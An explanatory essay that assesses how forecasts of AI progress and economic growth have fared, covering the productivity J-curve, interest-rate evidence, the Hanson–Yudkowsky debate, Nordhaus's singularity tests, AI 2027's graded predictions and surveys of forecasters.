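The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. If five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. The firm has also produced a better way of working, but statisticians don't count it as output. If all 100 workers then make 110 units the next year, measured productivity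 rises by 16 per cent, although the lasting improvement over the original 100 units is 10 per cent.

Weak productivity growth could precede a boom, as this explanation predicts, but it could also mean that the technology does not help much. Fortune compares the executives' reports to the paradox that Robert Solow described in 1987, when he saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity picked up in the following decade, but one case does not show that it always will. Better evidence would come from firms that reorganised early. If the J-curve is right, their productivity should already be rising while that of recent adopters stagnates or falls.

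### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption to shape the whole future of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy enormously but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. A better model speeds up only the first. Hospitals, courts and banks still have to find out where a product fails, change their rules and retrain their staff, and mistakes there do enough harm to justify caution.

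They also warn against measuring AI use by counting users. A 2024 survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Critics answer that AI can spread in ways that electricity could not, because a doctor or lawyer can open a chatbot without waiting for an employer to rewire the building. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, makes this argument. It also questions whether wide adoption matters for the most dramatic outcomes, since an AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they are ready. This second point affects forecasts of AI capability more than forecasts of output.

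The two sides later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that a system able to do nearly everything people do would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They therefore disagree largely about whether such systems are close, which productivity data collected before those systems arrive cannot settle.

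### What interest rates imply about expected growth

Financial markets offer a way to look further ahead. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed it in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Both push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. The standard equation is

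$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent. Expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

Fear of catastrophe also raises long-term interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. High rates could therefore reflect either hope or fear, while low rates suggest that investors expect neither rapid growth nor catastrophe soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link between rates and growth with data from several countries, where higher long-term real rates were associated with faster growth later.

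Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5 per cent above inflation for much of 2025, up from around zero or below in 2021. With the values above, a yield of 2.5 per cent corresponds to expected growth of 1.5 per cent a year. The rise since 2021 has obvious causes other than higher expected growth, including higher central bank rates and heavy government borrowing.

How much this counts against explosive growth depends on the probability one has in mind. Suppose growth in consumption per person stays at 2 per cent for ten years. It then either jumps to 30 per cent for the next twenty or stays where it is. The same equation, extended to include the uncertainty, gives these rates for a thirty-year bond:

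| Probability of the jump | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point to interest rates. Investors value a bond mainly for what it pays if growth stays ordinary, because they would be rich anyway if growth were explosive. Observed rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth almost certain. But we can't use them to tell whether investors put the probability at 10 per cent or zero, because ordinary movements in the bond market are several times larger than the resulting difference in rates.

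Investors may also be wrong. Someone who expected explosive growth could bet on it by selling long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before other investors agreed. The equation also treats everyone as sharing in the growth, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs would save more, which would push rates down even if the economy were about to boom.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct reaction by measuring US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simplest model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But the study covers only a few releases, and other news was also moving bond prices in those weeks.

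## How the forecasts of each approach have fared

Most of what both sides have forecast about AI and growth cannot be scored, because it has no date or outsiders cannot check it. A conditional forecast is wrong only if its condition is met and the predicted result does not follow. For example, Yudkowsky's central claim is about an AI that improves itself without human help. People still direct AI research, so the absence of an intelligence explosion by 2026 does not refute the claim.

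Forecasts of AI capability also need to be scored separately from forecasts of economic output. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would soon solve very hard mathematics problems, and that the American economy would therefore grow by 10 per cent a year, would have been right about the mathematics but wrong about the economy.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review on the forum LessWrong, searched about 700 pages of the 2008–2013 debate for claims that later events could test. For each claim, it assessed whether those events would have surprised Yudkowsky's followers or Hanson's more.

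| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a scanned human brain? | The copy, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learnt? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Does an improvement to one AI system help other projects? | Yes | Rarely | Hanson |
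| Which matters more, algorithms or compute? | Compute and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | Much less than it needs the right design | Unclear |
| Does progress take many small insights or a few large ones? | Many small | A few, perhaps ten | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, though its author could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

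The outcome of Hanson's forecasts about Cyc is the least disputed. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's database, and predicted that AI systems would be able to use it well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models learn from ordinary writing and do not need Cyc.

Yudkowsky thought a program as clever as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. But a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* estimates that the compute used in a training run rose more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while algorithms became only 44 times as efficient. The 44-fold figure, though, is the reduction in compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, which is a poor guide to progress at the frontier. At threefold a year, the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models, algorithms would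 have become about 6,600 times as efficient over those eight years, nearly matching the growth in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of this algorithmic gain appears only in large training runs, so the gain also depended on compute. Yudkowsky therefore badly underestimated the importance of compute, but algorithms contributed more than the 44-fold figure implies. His desktop estimate is still untested, because it concerns what an ideal programmer could achieve rather than what researchers would actually do.

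In the same experiments, two changes made up most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This favours Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few large insights, at least for pretraining. The 2023 review relied partly on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways. Both accounts could be true, since a few large changes may need hundreds of small fixes before they work at scale.

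Readers disagreed most about sharing knowledge between models. The review's author pointed out that researchers can sometimes combine two neural networks by averaging their weights. One commenter replied that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed almost impossible, and that laboratories mostly train new models from scratch. Others noted that averaging works if the models had the same early training, and that hobbyists were already training small models on text from GPT-4. So Yudkowsky has a reasonable case on direct exchange between separately trained models.

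The forecast that one AI project would keep its improvements to itself has fared poorly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind. Robin Hanson had predicted that designs would converge as the technology matured and that improvements would then spread. No company has kept a long lead so far, though companies may guard their methods more closely as those methods become more valuable.

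The evidence since 2023 has strengthened Yudkowsky's position on generality. He thought Hanson expected many specialised AI systems to trade skills. In 2026 the same few general models lead in mathematics, programming and many other fields. However, Yudkowsky has claimed more credit than the record supports. He later recalled arguing with Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that one simple design can learn many skills. The reviewer searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. The debate does contain a related prediction that an AI able to do a human's job in biology research could also learn many other jobs.

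The role of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learnt to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without human knowledge. Language models then made human writing central to AI. Newer models also practise on tasks with checkable answers, which could reduce their dependence on human writing, but they still start by learning from it.

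Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about the speed of change remains unresolved. Yudkowsky expected a jump over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", which Hanson thought very unlikely. AI has improved quickly but over years, with several companies at similar levels, as Hanson expected. However, Yudkowsky expected the jump only after AI could improve itself.

The review concludes that Hanson's preference for concepts with a record of successful prediction "looks like a pretty good policy". The results support this mainly for questions about an industry, such as whether designs converge and whether competitors benefit from one another's work. Hanson did badly on the question of what kind of program would be intelligent, where he trusted the experience of Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat. Seven overlapping questions are also too few to support a firm conclusion. One reader likened predictions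 to astrology if people still dispute their outcome after the fact, which is a fair criticism of at least the last two rows of the table.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used growth theory to work out what economic data should show if computers and AI were about to make growth accelerate without limit. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a simulation from an earlier version of the paper in which growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. The simulation assumes that the number of workers is constant, that technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25.

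It accelerates because the elasticity is above one, so capital gradually takes over production. In a simple version with one kind of capital,

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} \propto \left(\frac{\text{effective capital}}{\text{workers}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power 0.2. If capital starts with a third of income, a tenfold rise in effective capital per worker takes its share to 44 per cent, and a thousandfold rise takes it to 67 per cent. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise would cut capital's share to 5 per cent. A rising capital share is therefore a sign that machines are replacing labour, rather than that output is limited by tasks that still need people.

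Nordhaus checked several such signs and concluded that the singularity was "not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated some of his tests with data to mid-2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's finding, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | No, it was slowing | No break from recent levels |
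| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it would need about a century | Still rising |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it would need more than a century | Computing equipment's share of all equipment is back at its level of the early 2000s |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Dropped, because theory does not settle the direction |

The last row shows a weakness in the test based on the ratio of capital to output. If machines do all the work, output is Y = AK, so the ratio is 1/A. In the earlier example where growth rises from 3 to 30 per cent a year, A rises from one third to 1.4, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 0.7. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity, but the ratio could also fall during one. Stanford also left out the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to track, and productivity gains that official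 accounts miss, though it hopes to add those gains.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added more signs, including real interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. It grades each sign by comparing recent values with the range expected from data up to 2019. Values in the top 5 per cent of that range count as strong evidence of a transformation, those in the next 15 per cent as mild evidence, and those in the bottom 20 per cent as evidence against one.

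In July 2026, two signs gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. If nothing had changed, chance would produce about two mild results, two contradictory ones and less than one strong one. The results therefore lean slightly towards transformation. However, the two strong signs, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before today's AI. Stanford compares recent data with each trend's level in 2010, so a steady old trend can receive a high grade without speeding up.

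One of the new signs, the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain, tests more directly whether machines are replacing people. Suppose a server sells for $100. The assembler pays $10 to the owners of its capital, $20 to its workers and $70 for parts. If $40 of that $70 eventually goes to owners of capital earlier in the supply chain, capital's total share is 50 per cent. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines could make more machines without labour. In American electronics manufacturing, the share is flat or falling slightly.

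Nordhaus was right that growth would not take off in the five years after he published, but he deserves limited credit because he predicted "not near" without giving a date. His tests are also a poor measure of AI capability, because capital's share of income and productivity respond only after firms start using new systems.

### AI 2027 and the time horizon

*AI 2027* makes numerical predictions for specific dates, which its creators included so they could check them later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which they published in early 2026, gives each prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

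Overall, AI progressed at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025, though the exact figure depends on the averaging method. Averages that weight each category of prediction equally range from 58 to 66 per cent, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which kept closer to schedule. The graders preferred to weight categories equally because they are most uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. That reason is sensible, but the choice matters because a pace of 84 per cent would mean the forecast was much more accurate.

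The AI 2027 scenario clearly overestimated how quickly AI would improve on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says that the scenario forecast a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score at the end of the year was about 81 per cent.

The grade for how much AI speeds up programming may be too harsh. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) said the scenario had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial showing that AI tools slowed developers down. Suppose forecasters think AI makes programmers 20 per cent faster and predict 40 per cent a year later, but the true figures are zero and 20. They predicted the gain correctly, but because their starting estimate was too high, AI has only reached the level they thought it had a year earlier.

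If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place during 2027. The graders shift the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expect compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario is correct, which cannot be established from one year of data.

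Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. As predicted, AI assistants for everyday tasks struggled to find users, while coding agents became widely used. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that some were easy because they were already true when the scenario appeared. The scenario's leading AI company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual gap between the top American companies was at most about two months.

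METR's extrapolation of the time horizon erred in the opposite direction. At the seven-month doubling time in its 2025 paper, the longest time horizon would have risen from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 5.6 hours by May 2026. Doubling every four months would have raised it to about 11 hours. By then the best systems had reached 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure reliably, so progress on these tasks was well above the seven-month trend, but the exact gap is unknown.

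Starting from GPT-5, the horizon would reach one working month, or about 167 hours, in March 2029 if it doubles every seven months and in September 2027 if it doubles every four. METR was right that the horizon would keep growing exponentially or faster, but its rate was an average since 2019, which gave too much weight to the slower early years.

Underestimating algorithmic progress caused a larger error in models based on compute. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Bio Anchors, the report by Ajeya Cotra from which Davidson took his main range for the compute needed. Cotra and Davidson forecast the price of computing and companies' spending fairly accurately. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and the retrospective puts the actual figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 3.7-fold gain, while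 the retrospective's figure gives a 243-fold gain.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an unrepresentative case that also distorts the comparison between algorithms and compute in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate. Davidson's forecast had the same error even though he used a standard research equation, because the rate of progress is an input to that equation.

### Panels of forecasters

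Forecasters without a shared model predicted AI capabilities fairly well. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the actual results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
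| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores while the survey was under way, so some participants had more up-to-date scores to work from than others. The large error on Cybench seems to have two causes. Some forecasters relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

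Half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were about as accurate as those who expected this later, so predicting next year's test scores well is little evidence for anyone's date for full automation. The participants also overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

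Economists have made more detailed forecasts about output, though nobody can score them yet. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

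The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above the 2 per cent typical of official and private forecasts. The groups also agreed fairly closely about AI. Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 61 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 62 per cent. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

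If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3 per cent a year in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050. AI specialists expect 3.7 and 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. In that scenario, economists were 80 per cent confident that growth in 2050 would lie between 1 and 7 per cent, so even the top of that range is far below 30 per cent.

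Predictions for such a world vary widely between growth models. In Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work makes the economy 19 per cent richer. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points a year, close to the gap between the economists' 2.5 and 3.5 per cent. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machines that could replace workers at a low enough cost would push annual growth above 30 per cent. The economists expected slower growth for practical reasons, including slow adoption, an ageing population, trade conflicts and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

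Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different expectations about AI progress. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance of best describing 2030. If it doesn't occur, their forecast of 3.5 per cent growth under that scenario can't be tested, but the 14 per cent probability can still be assessed.

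### Simple extrapolation as a rival

It has been hard to forecast output more accurately than by extrapolating the recent trend. Hanson's preferred model of growth eras, for example, implied that the world economy would grow much faster after 2000 than it did. American output growth in mid-2026 was still near its historical average. This record may be only weak evidence for extrapolation, since extrapolation would forecast the same growth right up to the start of an explosion.

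Simple extrapolation has usually underestimated progress in AI capability. For example, many participants in the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple, but the starting figure they saw relied on OpenAI data from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. METR's seven-month trend also underestimated progress.

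More elaborate forecasts did not reliably do better. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and the compute-based models of Cotra and Davidson assumed a much too slow rate of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner extrapolated several trends at once. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that by mid-2026 AI revenue was well behind the rate of about $100 billion a year that he had sketched. It still rates his forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 as "open".

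Extending a trend also requires choices. The doubling time in METR's data depends on how much weight the early years get. People who favoured the recent data did better this time, but the same approach would have misled anyone who extended the fast American productivity growth of the late 1990s. In the AI Digest survey, the RE-Bench result fell in the middle range of forecasts. Participants who forecast that range relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement, but Epoch AI notes that different extrapolations seemed to give different forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants expected fast progress because companies tune their models to that test, and the median forecast was too high.

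### Outcomes that fit both approaches

Ordinary output growth up to 2026 is consistent with both approaches. Growth models with weak links predict modest gains as long as people still do essential work. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its trend until an AI suddenly becomes decisive, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to use AI in their own research before most of the economy adopts it.

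Heavy spending on data centres also does little to show which forecasts are right. In GATE, investors buy chips because they expect automation to be profitable, while scenarios such as *AI 2027* assume the same spending because larger training runs produce better models. Spending would also rise if investors were mistaken about future profits.

Faster progress in AI research is also consistent with both approaches. The recent speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic could be a temporary spurt, which Jones's research equation allows, or the start of an intelligence explosion. Distinguishing between them will require later data on whether the rate of progress falls back or keeps rising.
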